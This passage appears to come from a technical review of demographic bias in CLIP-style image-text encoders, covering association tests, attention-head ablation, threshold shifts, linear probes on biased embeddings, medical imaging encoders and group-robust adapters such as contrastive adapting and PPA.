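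The rates behind these gaps also matter. On FairFace, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 labelled 13% of the faces as criminal, while both LAION versions of ViT-L/14 did so for only 3%. When a label is that rare, a small difference becomes a large ratio. For example, rates of 1.5% and 4.5% give a gap of 2.0, although they are only three percentage points apart. A user might reasonably prefer the model with the larger gap but fewer harmful labels. Each row of the table is a single model, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training.

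A larger sample helps with that last problem. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, studied 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. They used association tests, which compare how close two groups lie to pleasant and unpleasant words or images. For each item x, such as a photograph of a person:

s(x) = average cosine with pleasant items − average cosine with unpleasant items

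The effect size d is the difference between the two groups' average s, divided by the standard deviation of s over both groups. If d is 0.5, the first group lies closer to the pleasant items by half a standard deviation.

Ghate and colleagues ran 26 such tests on each model and fitted a regression to the 3,406 results. The training dataset predicted the effect size, but the architecture, the number of parameters and the size of the dataset did not. The result for dataset size conflicts with that of Berg and colleagues, who had compared nine CLIP models and found less gender bias in those trained on more data. In Ghate's tests, the lowest effect sizes came from models trained on small collections such as Conceptual 12M, whose creators had replaced people's names with the word "person". The highest came from models trained on the DFN datasets, for which a neural network had picked the training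 pairs. Compared with Conceptual 12M, effect sizes were 0.61 higher for DFN and 0.35 higher for OpenAI's data.

The regression does not establish that filtered data make CLIP more prejudiced, because it pooled tests about race, gender and age with tests about flowers and insects or musical instruments and weapons. A model gets a higher score if it places flowers nearer to pleasant words than insects, which most people would call understanding the words. These non-human tests also gave the largest effects. When photographs of people were compared with pleasant and unpleasant words, which is closest to what a zero-shot classifier does, the average effects for race and age ran opposite to the usual human prejudice. Young people were the more pleasant group in text alone, but old people were in images alone, so the two encoders can have different biases. Berg and colleagues had also found association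 tests unstable for CLIP.

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) measured errors rather than associations. They tested 194 public models, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, on zero-shot classification of CelebA faces as blond or not blond. Of the four combinations of hair colour and gender, the models usually did worst on blond men.

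Sarridis and colleagues picked out 26 comparisons in which only the size of the encoder changed. The larger encoder had higher ImageNet accuracy in 25 of them, by 2.6 points on average, but lower worst-group accuracy on CelebA in 16, with an average change of −0.6 points. Across all the models, those with more parameters tended to have higher worst-group accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.48, where 1 would mean a perfect match between the two rankings), but larger models are often also newer and trained on better data.

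The amount of training data had a somewhat stronger correlation with worst-group accuracy on CelebA (0.57). The evidence on data quality is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. The paper's headline gain of up to 25 points from curated data comes from a test with pictures of cars. On CelebA, models trained on the filtered DataComp-1B averaged 81% worst-group accuracy, against 53% for the unfiltered pool of the same size. But models trained on the filtered DFN-2B averaged 73%, lower than the 78% for models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which the paper treats as unfiltered. These averages also mix different architectures.

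The two large studies can both be right about filtered data, because filtering tends to strengthen the links between images and words in general. This can strengthen an association between a group and pleasantness, and also make blond hair on a man easier to recognise. Size and ImageNet accuracy are not reliable guides to an encoder's bias. The pattern of bias also changes from one encoder to the next, so an adapter that works on one has to be retrained and retested on another.

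### Does bias in the embedding show up in the results?

Association tests measure only embeddings, and a pattern in the embeddings need not affect a given result, as the glasses example in the previous section shows. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether bias in the embeddings carries over to zero-shot retrieval with CLIP ViT-B/32, CLIP ViT-L/14 and BLIP-2, another image-text model.

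One experiment used 1,000 portraits for each of six groups, such as Black women and White men, made by blending faces from the Chicago Face Database. The researchers first measured how much closer each portrait was, in embedding space, to 25 very positive words than to 25 very negative ones. They then retrieved the 500 texts that best matched the portrait from a set of about 20,000, each built around a single word, and averaged human ratings of how positive those 500 words were. For each group, they calculated the rank correlation between the two measures across its 1,000 portraits. Other experiments used texts to search for images, or examined which groups appeared in the results. The average correlation across all 114 analyses was 0.83.

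A high correlation was to be expected because both measures come from the same cosine similarities, so a portrait that lies close to 25 negative words will probably retrieve other negative words too. In addition, about a third of the 114 analyses were baselines that tested something other than bias, such as whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words. Ghate and colleagues reply that the link isn't automatic, since its strength varied by group. When BLIP-2 retrieved images using texts about a group, the correlation was 0.86 for White women but only 0.51 for Asian men.

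The correlations also describe differences between portraits within a group, where a portrait with a more negative embedding gets more negative words. The embeddings also differed between groups, with Black women closest to negative words and Asian women closest to positive ones. This difference probably carries over to retrieval, but the correlations don't measure how much, or how large the gap between Black women and White men is in the results.

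The result is mildly encouraging for adapters. Zero-shot predictions come directly from comparing the image embedding with the texts, so a correction to the embedding should reach the prediction. It may not if someone trains another classifier on top of the embedding. Ghate and colleagues cite earlier work on language models in which reducing bias before fine-tuning did little to prevent discriminatory results afterwards.

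### Removing four attention heads

Two studies from 2026 examined where biased predictions go wrong. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, looked for bias in the encoder's attention heads. A Vision Transformer divides an image into patches and processes them in layers. In each layer, several attention heads combine information from different patches. The ViT-L/14 encoder has 384 heads, in 24 layers of 16. Before it is scaled to length one, the image embedding is a sum that includes a contribution from every head, so one can compare each head's contribution with text embeddings.

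Yasser and colleagues tested a ViT-L/14, trained on 2 billion LAION image-text pairs, by having it assign 25,416 FACET images to 42 occupations without further training. For each attention head and occupation, they averaged the head's contribution over all photographs of that occupation. They compared this average with texts for the occupation and for demographic groups, such as "man", "woman" and "older person", and flagged heads whose average was clearly more similar to one demographic text than to the others. To "remove" a head, they replaced its contribution with its average over all images, which made the contribution the same for every photograph.

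They measured bias with Cramér's V, which shows how strongly two labels go together, here a person's perceived gender and the predicted occupation:

V = √(χ² / (N · (min(G, K) − 1)))

N is the number of images, G the number of groups and K the number of predicted classes. χ² measures how far the counts depart from the counts expected if gender made no difference. V is 0 if men and women receive the same mix of predictions and 1 if the association between gender and predicted class is as strong as possible.

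Removing four heads in the last three layers lowered V for gender from 0.381 to 0.362. Accuracy rose slightly, from 64.3% to 64.7%. When Yasser and colleagues removed four random heads from the same layers instead, V stayed at 0.381 on average. The overall effect was thus small, but for photographs of doctors it was large:

| Photographs of doctors | Labelled "doctor", before → after | Labelled "nurse", before → after |
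|---|---|---|
| 180 men | 37.2% → 38.3% | 39.4% → 36.7% |
| 179 women | 13.4% → 29.6% | 78.2% → 55.3% |

Removing a single head in the final layer produced most of this change. Accuracy on doctors rose by 7.6 percentage points, but accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4. The encoder had been using gender to distinguish the two occupations, which caused errors on female doctors but helped identify female nurses. Without this cue, the model labelled more nurses "doctor". Yasser and colleagues conclude that removing heads helps to diagnose bias but doesn't correct it, because it shifts the bias from one class to another.

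For age, the same method found three heads, but removing them barely changed V (from 0.224 to 0.222). The model recognised 89% of young security guards but only 45% of older ones, and V for this class rose slightly after the removal, though there were only 29 older guards. Information about age may be spread over many heads, or the method may be worse at finding it.

The gender result also has a weakness. To choose the cut-offs for flagging heads, Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 combinations on the same images they used for the final result and kept the one that gave the lowest V without a loss of accuracy. They didn't select the random heads this way, so the comparison doesn't rule out that part of the small overall improvement is luck. Luck is less likely to explain the large change for female doctors.

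An adapter works on the final summed embedding, so it can't switch off a single attention head. It can weaken a direction in the embedding that separates men from women, but other heads may write useful information along the same direction. If the encoder relies on gender to recognise nurses, an adapter that only removes gender will probably run into the same trade-off between doctors and nurses. To improve both, it would have to strengthen other clues, such as clothing or equipment, which requires training that takes the occupations into account. For age, the results don't identify a single place in the encoder where a correction works and that an adapter could imitate.

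### A threshold in the wrong place

Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation*, found a problem that is much easier to repair. They used 11,299 frontal photographs from Adience, a set of faces from Flickr, and three of OpenAI's encoders to predict gender, once from the whole face and once from small crops around the eyes. The classifier calculates

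score = u · (v_male − v_female)

where u is the image embedding and v_male and v_female are averages over ten text descriptions. A score above zero means "male".

ViT-L/14 correctly classified 97.6% of men and 93.7% of women from whole faces. From eye crops, it correctly classified 98.8% of men but only 54.9% of women. Low resolution wasn't the main reason for the drop, since the model was still more accurate for women on whole faces shrunk to a quarter of their size than on full-size eye crops.

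Women still tended to score lower than men, but many women's scores had moved above zero. Suppose women score 0.01 on average and men 0.03. A threshold of zero then labels nearly everyone male, while a threshold of 0.02 separates the two groups fairly well. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues chose a new threshold for each encoder on separate training images. They also trained linear support vector machines, a kind of linear probe fitted to give the widest margin between two classes.

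| Accuracy on eye crops, men / women | Threshold at zero | Threshold moved | Linear classifier on image embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 97.7% / 49.8% | 81.6% / 77.8% | 76.7% / 82.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | 98.8% / 54.9% | 82.5% / 87.6% | 84.9% / 86.7% |
| ResNet-50x16 | 99.0% / 33.9% | 75.9% / 76.7% | 72.7% / 79.3% |

Changing a single decision threshold removed most of the gap between men and women and, for ViT-L/14, raised overall accuracy from 75.6% to 85.3%. The linear classifiers had hundreds of adjustable weights, but even the best of them, which used the similarity scores as well as the embeddings, reached only 86.2%. The embeddings already contained most of the necessary information, but the zero-shot rule used the wrong threshold. The remaining errors come from men and women whose scores overlap, so no threshold can separate them.

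It makes sense to check whether a new threshold is enough before training an adapter. Choosing a threshold requires some labelled images, but it doesn't change the embeddings, so it can't harm other zero-shot tasks.

In this study, though, gender was the class to predict, so a shift of the threshold automatically traded errors on men against errors on women. When gender is a protected attribute and the task is something else, one threshold may not be enough. Suppose a classifier labels people "doctor" if their similarity to "doctor" exceeds their similarity to "nurse" by some threshold, and the typical differences are these (the values are invented):

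- male doctors: 0.02
- male nurses: 0.00
- female doctors: −0.01
- female nurses: −0.03

Any threshold low enough to accept the female doctors also accepts the male nurses. Separate thresholds for men and women would solve this, but the classifier would then need each person's gender as an input. An adapter could instead raise the women's scores by 0.03, after which a threshold of 0.01 would sort all four groups correctly. The adapter would not need a gender label for each new photograph, because gender is easy to infer from the embedding.

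## What happens when a linear probe is trained on biased embeddings

A zero-shot classifier can only pass on the bias of CLIP's two encoders. A linear probe drops the text encoder but adds a new source of bias, its training labels. Its errors can therefore have two origins:

- **Inherited bias** comes from the embedding. If the encoder records blond hair less clearly in photographs of men, the probe starts with worse evidence about them.
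- **Newly learned bias** comes from the labelled examples. If most blond people in the training set are women, the probe can lower its average error by treating a female face as a sign of blond hair, even if the encoder records everyone's hair equally well.

The encoder plays a part in newly learned bias too, because a probe can only use gender if the embedding reveals it.

### Why ordinary training uses gender to predict hair colour

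CelebA's training set has 162,770 pictures. *ExMap* (2024) gives the number in each group:

| | Blond | Not blond | Share blond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 22,880 | 71,629 | 24% |
| Men | 1,387 | 66,874 | 2% |

A probe that misclassified every blond man and no one else would still have an average accuracy of 99.1%, so ordinary training gains very little from classifying blond men correctly.

That doesn't yet explain why the probe would use gender. On its own, gender is a poor guide to hair colour. Labelling all women blond and all men dark-haired would be right for only 55% of the pictures, whereas labelling everyone dark-haired would be right for 85%. Gender helps when the hair is hard to judge. Suppose a dimly lit photograph shows hair that is ten times as likely to belong to a blond person as to a dark-haired one. By Bayes' rule, this evidence multiplies the odds in the training set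 by ten:

- woman: 10 × 22,880/71,629 = 3.2, a 76% probability of blond
- man: 10 × 1,387/66,874 = 0.21, a 17% probability of blond

The best guess is "blond" for the woman and "dark" for the man, although their hair looks the same.

A small model shows what this does to accuracy. Let the embedding contain a hair score that follows a bell curve, with the averages for blond and dark-haired people three standard deviations apart. The score works equally well for men and women, so there is no inherited bias. With CelebA's group sizes, the best possible classifiers have these accuracies:

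| | Using the hair score only | Using the hair score and gender |
|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 82% | 87% |
| Blond men | 82% | 58% |
| Dark-haired women | 98% | 97% |
| Dark-haired men | 98% | 99.7% |
| Average | 95.7% | 96.4% |

Using gender raises average accuracy by less than a point but lowers accuracy for blond men by 24 points. If the embedding encodes gender in a form the probe can use, ordinary training will produce a probe that uses it.

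Real networks show a similar pattern. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 (not a CLIP model) on the same CelebA task. Its test accuracy was 94.8% on average but only 41.1% for the worst group. On the training set, it classified even the worst group almost perfectly, so it had memorised those pictures without learning a rule that worked on new ones. With a strong penalty on large weights, the network could no longer memorise them, and worst-group accuracy was only 40.4% even on the training set. A linear probe resembles this second case, since a few hundred weights can't memorise 162,770 pictures. Zhang and Ré found that probes on CLIP's embeddings also tend to do badly on blond men.

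### How inherited and newly learned bias combine

With two classes, only the difference between the probe's two scores matters, so one can write the probe as a single score that is positive for "blond":

score = a · h + b · g + c

Here h is the embedding's evidence of blond hair, g is 1 for women and 0 for men, and training sets the weights a, b and c. Now suppose the encoder mixes some gender into the hair evidence, so that h = t + δ · g, where t is the evidence without the mixing. Then

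score = a · t + (a · δ + b) · g + c

The prediction depends on the sum of the inherited bias, a · δ, and the newly learned bias, b. There is reason to think δ isn't zero for CLIP. According to *SegDebias* (2025), earlier work found that CLIP often relies on gendered facial features, such as the eyes or nose, when it predicts hair colour.

In CelebA's training set, the odds of being blond are about 15 times as high for women as for men. In the model above, average accuracy is therefore best when the total effect of gender is ln 15, or about 2.7. Training adds 1.7 if the encoder contributes 1.0 and 2.7 if it contributes nothing, so the probe is equally biased in both cases. If men and women in the training set were equally likely to be blond, the best total would be zero, and training would set b to −1.0 to cancel the encoder's contribution of 1.0.

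With plenty of data, the labels can therefore matter more than the encoder's original bias, but only if the probe learns b properly. If the training set contains only women, g is the same for everyone and the probe can't learn how to correct men's scores. With few examples, the estimate of b is unreliable. And if the encoder records men's hair less clearly, rather than just shifting their scores, no value of b will restore the missing information.

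Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, tested what happens when a group is missing from the probe's training data. They first trained a network to tell old faces from young ones on a subset of CelebA that over-represented old men and young women. They then froze the network and retrained only its last layer, which amounts to training a linear probe, on pictures of women only, half of them old and half young. The retrained network was still more likely to call men old.

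The bias also persisted when Salman and colleagues used equal numbers of men and women, balanced by age. In the simple model above, balanced data should have cancelled the bias. A likely reason it didn't is that the network had learned only to separate old from young, so its features may not have represented gender separately enough for the last layer to subtract it. CLIP's embeddings represent gender much more clearly, which should make the correction easier, but Salman and colleagues didn't test CLIP. In another experiment, they created an artificial bias by adding a yellow square to photographs of dogs, and balanced data removed the bias only if they retrained the whole network.

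The amount of new data matters too. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, started with one network trained to classify gender and three trained on other attributes, such as wearing a hat. They fine-tuned each on 1,024 CelebA images per task. Starting from the gender network made the result more biased than starting from the others for four of eleven attributes, including blond hair. The difference disappeared with enough images, around 512 for earrings and 4,096 for bags under the eyes. Inherited bias had more effect when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender or harder to learn than gender. Wang and Russakovsky retrained every layer, so a probe on a frozen encoder may need more data to overcome the same bias, or may not overcome it with any amount of data.

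Even balanced data may not be enough in practice. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined last-layer retraining on medical data. They found that retraining on a small, group-balanced set can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves the classifier susceptible to misleading correlations.

### OpenAI's linear classifier on FairFace

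When OpenAI introduced CLIP in 2021, it compared zero-shot CLIP ViT-L/14 with a logistic regression, a common kind of linear probe, trained on the same encoder's features. Both had to predict the race, gender and age labels in FairFace. The table shows accuracy for people labelled White and for the other six race groups combined:

| Task | White, zero-shot → probe | Other groups, zero-shot → probe |
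|---|---|---|
| Race | 58.3% → 93.4% | 91.3% → 92.8% |
| Gender | 95.9% → 96.5% | 97.2% → 97.7% |
| Age | 57.1% → 63.8% | 54.3% → 63.1% |

On race, the probe shrank the gap between the two columns from 33 points to less than one. The image features contained the information to recognise White faces, so the zero-shot classifier's problem probably lay in the class texts, which the probe doesn't use. This supports the explanation suggested earlier for OpenAI's audit, that the word "White" matches White faces only weakly.

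Zero-shot gender classification was already accurate across the 14 combinations of race and gender, ranging from 95.3% for White women to 98.3% for Indian women and Middle Eastern men. The linear probe's accuracy ranged from 96.2% for Southeast Asian men to 99.2% for Latino women. Average accuracy rose slightly, but the gap between the best and worst groups stayed at three percentage points, and accuracy fell for Latino men, Indian women and Middle Eastern women.

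These conditions favoured the probe because FairFace is roughly balanced by race and the protected attribute was itself the class to predict. Training therefore did not reward using that attribute as a shortcut to another label. On CelebA, the same ability to read gender from the embedding makes the shortcut possible. OpenAI also cautioned that high and equal accuracy doesn't make a system harmless. A company could point to better accuracy for an under-represented group to justify using facial recognition in ways that harm that group.

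### Do more biased CLIP models produce more biased classifiers?

If inherited bias were the main problem, choosing a less biased encoder should lead to fairer results. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) tested this with ten public CLIP models that had similar general accuracy but different levels of bias. They trained a two-layer network to connect each frozen image encoder to the same frozen language model. The combined systems answered questions about images and wrote captions.

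Ramos and colleagues measured bias in the CLIP models with MaxSkew@1000 on FairFace and with differences between groups in how often CLIP found the right caption for an image. For the combined systems, they measured differences in the quality of answers and captions, and how strongly the outputs were associated with gender or skin tone. None of the 28 rank correlations they calculated between bias in CLIP and bias in the combined systems was statistically significant. The strongest, between ethnicity bias in CLIP and skin-tone bias in the combined system, was 0.61 (p = 0.06).

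With only ten models, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. But most of the correlations were weak, and no bias measure, task or protected attribute gave consistently strong ones.

Ramos and colleagues attribute the result to convergence. All ten encoders had to fit the same language model, so training made their translated embeddings more alike, and the average similarity between models rose from 0.940 to 0.994. This is plausible, but the similarity measure covers everything in the images, so two models' embeddings could be nearly identical overall and still differ in how they represent men and women. A correlation may also be hard to find because a CLIP model's bias varies with what the images show. Among the 29 models that Ramos and colleagues first examined, the one with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall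 had the highest bias on photographs with guitars.

The convergence explanation doesn't apply directly to a plain linear probe, which has no language model to fit and can't reshape the embedding as a two-layer network can. But shared training labels could have a similar effect, because they push probes on different encoders towards the same total effect of gender, as in the CelebA calculation.

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on six frozen encoders, including CLIP ViT-B/16 and BiomedCLIP, to detect ten findings in chest X-rays, such as fluid around the lungs. They removed the linear signal of one patient characteristic at a time from the embeddings, retrained the probe and measured how much its AUROC fell. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the finding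 scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A probe could predict patients' sex from the embeddings with an average AUROC of 0.94, but removing the information about sex lowered the AUROC for the findings by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to predict (0.77), but removing the information about it lowered the AUROC for the findings by 0.018, the largest drop for any characteristic. The strength of the association between a characteristic and a finding in the data explained about half of the variation in these drops. The choice of encoder explained no detectable part of the variation, and the ranking of the 24 characteristics was almost the same for all six encoders.

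Kim and colleagues tested only six encoders, on data from one hospital and with thousands of labelled images per finding. Their results suggest that changing the encoder does little to stop a probe from using a shortcut that helps predict its training labels. The results don't rule out that an encoder's own bias persists when labels are scarce or a group is missing, as it did in Salman's experiment.

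### Linear probes on frozen medical encoders

Frozen encoders are popular in medicine because labelled scans are scarce. *A Fairness Audit of Medical Imaging Foundation Models* and *Benchmarking Multimodal Clinical Foundation Models to Reveal Significant Demographic Disparities*, two 2026 papers with matching results, examine three of these encoders on chest CT scans. The classifiers were linear probes and small neural networks, and their main task was to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs.

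All three encoders are related to CLIP. BiomedCLIP is a CLIP model trained on 15 million biomedical images and captions. MedSigLIP also learned to match images with texts, but its loss is computed separately for each pair instead of with a softmax over the batch. MedImageInsight learned from medical images with texts and labels.

Gaps between age groups were larger than those by gender and by race or ethnicity on all eight tasks, seven of which predicted patients' later health. The underdiagnosis rate, the share of ill patients classified as healthy, was 63–80% for patients aged 18 to 40 and 31–41% for those aged 75 to 90. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* also reports gaps by age and more equal results by sex and race.

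The age gap may have different causes in different encoders. For younger patients, MedSigLIP and BiomedCLIP had an AUROC of about 0.51, barely better than chance, so changing the threshold would not have helped. Either the embeddings lacked the necessary information about these patients or the classifiers had too few examples to learn from. For MedImageInsight, training that discouraged the use of age cut the gap from 0.333 to 0.069 and lowered AUROC by only 0.011. This suggests that much of its gap came from using age as a shortcut, similar to how a CelebA probe uses gender. The same training didn't work reliably for BiomedCLIP.

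In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) test more directly whether a gap is inherited. They trained logistic regressions on frozen features to detect 13 findings in chest X-rays, with one decision threshold for all patients. They used nine public encoders for this task, including CLIP ViT-L/14, BiomedCLIP and SigLIP 2, another image-text model. They also used an encoder with random weights, which can't have learned any bias because it was never trained.

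Within hospitals, the race groups with the highest and lowest false-positive rates differed by a median of 9.2 percentage points for the public encoders and 9.3 for the random one. Pretraining on racially balanced X-rays didn't narrow the gap (9.6 points). These gaps can therefore arise without a biased encoder, either from the probe's training data or from differences between the groups, such as patients' age or how common a disease is.

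Most of the race gap appeared only when a threshold was applied to the probes' scores. None of the 117 probes on public encoders showed a significant race difference in AUROC at either of the two hospitals that recorded race, although the groups were too small to rule out moderate differences. At the hospital with the larger gap, the group with the fewest false alarms often also had the most missed findings, which happens when one group's scores are lower overall. For age, 64 of the 117 probes also had significant differences in AUROC within hospitals, so a new threshold would solve only part of the problem.

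The distinction between thresholds and AUROC may also explain why two studies seem to disagree about whether removing age from the embedding helps. Kim and colleagues removed age, heart failure and an irregular heartbeat together, and the differences in AUROC between age groups didn't shrink. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, measured errors at a fixed threshold instead. They erased the linearly readable information about sex, race and age from BiomedCLIP embeddings of X-rays and trained small neural networks on the result. Before erasure, the underdiagnosis rate for patients under 40 was 16.7 percentage points higher than for the largest age group. Erasure reduced this gap to 5.4 points and lowered overall AUROC by about 0.02. For patients aged 80 and over, however, the underdiagnosis rate went from 2.7 points below that of the largest age group to 3.5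 points above it.

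## Linear probes and adapters trained for equal accuracy across groups

Erasing age from BiomedCLIP embeddings helped younger patients but hurt the oldest. Another approach leaves the demographic information in the embedding and changes the training objective so that relying on gender or age no longer lowers the training loss. Zhang and Ré tested this in 2022 by training linear probes and adapters on the same frozen embeddings, using both ordinary objectives and ones meant to protect the worst group. On CelebA hair colour with CLIP ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy was 12% for an ordinary probe and 36% for an ordinary adapter. With the best of the protective objectives, both reached about 90%.

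### The methods compared

Zhang and Ré assumed that nobody had labelled the groups in the training images. For CelebA, this means that the training program sees each person's hair colour but not their gender. Besides zero-shot classification, an ordinary probe and an ordinary adapter, they tested two existing methods that need only embeddings:

- **WiSE-FT** (weight-space ensembling) trains an ordinary probe and then takes a weighted average of its weights and those of the zero-shot classifier.
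- **DFR** (deep feature reweighting) trains a probe on data in which every group is the same size. One version discards images from the larger groups ("subsampling"), and the other repeats images from the smaller ones ("upsampling"). DFR normally needs group labels, so Zhang and Ré used a substitute. They made a preliminary prediction for each training image and treated correctly and incorrectly predicted images as different groups.

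They also proposed a method of their own, contrastive adapting, which trains the same kind of two-layer adapter with a different objective.

### Contrastive adapting step by step

If a zero-shot classifier does well on a class overall but fails on one group within it, that group's embeddings must lie far from the class text. Zhang and Ré suspected that they also lie far from the rest of the class. They found that worst-group accuracy tended to be higher when the groups within a class were more similar to each other, and that ordinary adapter training on CelebA could fail to bring the groups together. They also supported their suspicion with a nearest-neighbour test, which used CLIP ResNet-50 to give each CelebA test image the label of the most similar training image. Worst-group accuracy was only 19.4%, so about four in five images in that group were most similar to an image from the other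 hair-colour class.

Contrastive adapting tries to pull these separated groups together:

1. Make a preliminary prediction for every training image and compare it with the true class.
2. Pick an image with a wrong prediction as the "anchor", for example a blond man predicted to be dark-haired.
3. Draw 2,048 "positives", which are images of the same class with correct predictions. Here they would mostly be blond women.
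4. Find the 4,096 images from other classes whose original embeddings are most similar to the anchor's, and draw 2,048 "negatives" from them. Here they would mostly be dark-haired men.
5. Adjust the adapter so that the anchor moves towards the positives and away from the negatives.
6. Rebalance the training images by repeating those with wrong predictions until each class has as many of them as it has correct ones. Use these images to train the adapter in the usual way, by moving each embedding towards the text of its class.

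Training alternates between the last two kinds of update. The loss for an anchor u in step 5 is

loss(u) = −(1/P) · Σₚ ln [ exp(s(u, p)/τ) / (exp(s(u, p)/τ) + Σₘ exp(s(u, m)/τ)) ]

where p runs over the P positives, m runs over the negatives, and s is the cosine similarity between two embeddings after they have passed through the adapter. The temperature τ is 0.1. With one positive and one negative, suppose the blond man has a similarity of 0.6 to a blond woman and 0.9 to a dark-haired man. The fraction is then e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁹), or about 0.05, and the loss is 3.05. If the adapter swaps the two similarities, the loss falls to 0.05.

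Zhang and Ré tried making the preliminary predictions with zero-shot classification and with K-means, an algorithm that sorts embeddings into a chosen number of clusters, here one per class. They used K-means for CelebA because it gave better results on the validation images. Gender is one of the main ways CLIP's embeddings of people differ, so the two clusters may largely have separated women from men. If so, the images that don't match their cluster are blond men and dark-haired women, the two combinations that contradict the shortcut from gender to hair colour. Step 6 would then repeat the 1,387 blond men until they were as numerous as the 22,880 blond women. The dark-haired class already has similar numbers of men and women, so after rebalancing, gender would no longer help to predict hair colour.

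### Results on CelebA

These are the results on identical embeddings, averaged over three training runs:

| Worst-group / average accuracy on CelebA | CLIP ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 74.0% / 81.9% | 62.1% / 71.9% |
| Zero-shot, with gender in the class texts | 70.8% / 82.6% | 72.4% / 81.8% |
| Ordinary linear probe | 11.9% / 94.7% | 28.3% / 94.7% |
| Ordinary adapter | 36.1% / 94.2% | 36.7% / 94.2% |
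| WiSE-FT | 85.6% / 88.6% | 80.0% / 87.4% |
| DFR probe, subsampled | 76.9% / 92.5% | 76.3% / 92.1% |
| DFR probe, upsampled | 89.6% / 91.8% | 83.7% / 91.2% |
| Contrastive adapter | 90.0% / 90.7% | 84.6% / 90.4% |

(The paper's introduction gives 6.0% as a worst-group accuracy on CelebA, but according to its tables that figure belongs to Living-17, a set of animal photographs.)

Ordinary training raised average accuracy by more than 12 points over zero-shot classification but greatly reduced accuracy for the worst group. Someone who checked only the average would have chosen the ordinary probe, which has the lowest worst-group accuracy in the table.

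WiSE-FT did better on the worst group than either of the two classifiers it averages, probably because they make opposite mistakes that partly cancel when their weights are averaged. The ordinary probe labels too many blond men dark-haired, while zero-shot ResNet-50 must often label dark-haired people blond. If about 15% of the test images show blond people, as in the training set, its average accuracy of 81.9% implies that it mislabels at least one in six dark-haired people.

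The best methods lose some average accuracy. The small model in the previous section shows why. Its hair score separates blond from dark-haired people by three standard deviations. If all four groups count equally, the best classifier ignores gender, puts its cut-off halfway between the two hair colours, and classifies 93.3% of each group correctly. Average accuracy falls from 96.4% to 93.3% because the new cut-off labels more dark-haired people blond, and most people are dark-haired.

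If the test images have the same mix of groups as the training set, eight or nine in every 1,000 show blond men. The ordinary ResNet-50 probe classifies about one of these men correctly, and the contrastive adapter at least seven. But the adapter makes 40 more mistakes per 1,000 images overall, so it must make about 47 more on everyone else. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does and on whether equal accuracy matters more than the total number of mistakes.

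### Does the objective matter more than the adapter?

In Zhang and Ré's CelebA results, the training method appears to matter much more than the adapter, although they presented their results as a case for adapters trained in a new way. With ordinary training, replacing the probe with an adapter raised worst-group accuracy by 24 points for ResNet-50 and 8 points for ViT-L/14. Keeping the probe and training it with upsampled DFR raised worst-group accuracy by 78 and 55 points, respectively.

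The upsampled DFR probe and the contrastive adapter performed similarly. For ResNet-50, their worst-group accuracies differed by 0.4 points, about the same as the standard deviation between training runs (0.3 points for the probe and 0.4 for the adapter). The probe had slightly higher average accuracy on both encoders, although it is far smaller.

Work on other networks supports the idea that rebalancing the groups accounts for most of the improvement. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) examines why retraining only a network's last layer, in effect a linear probe, often helps rare groups. The experiments used an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and the language model BERT, not CLIP. Retraining didn't help when the new data had the same group imbalance as the original data, but better-balanced data drastically improved worst-group accuracy.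 The paper also found that two methods that work without group labels succeed mostly because they balance the groups indirectly.

Results on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, complicate this explanation. About 95% of the water birds in the training set have a water background, so a classifier can use the background as a shortcut. With ResNet-50 embeddings, the better of the two DFR probes reached a worst-group accuracy of only 63.9%, against 83.7% for the contrastive adapter. The adapter needed both parts of its training objective on this dataset. When Zhang and Ré removed the contrastive loss and kept only the rebalanced training, the adapter reached 56.3%. With only the contrastive loss, it reached 60.7%, and results varied a lot between runs.

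The Waterbirds result could mean that an adapter can do something a linear probe can't, or that the DFR probe was trained with inaccurate guesses of the groups. Zhang and Ré can't tell which explanation is right because they never trained a probe and an adapter with the same robust objective. They also didn't test each part of the contrastive objective separately on CelebA.

### Project-Probe-Aggregate

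*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025), by Zhu, Cui and colleagues, fills the first of these gaps. It proposes a better way to guess the groups, uses the guessed groups to train a plain linear probe, and then applies the same objective to an adapter. The method (PPA) has three steps.

**Project.** PPA first builds a classifier that is meant to be biased, so that its mistakes reveal the groups. To do this, it removes from each image embedding everything that lies along the directions of the class texts. If the rows of the matrix Z are the text embeddings, the program multiplies each image embedding by

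Π = I − Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹Z

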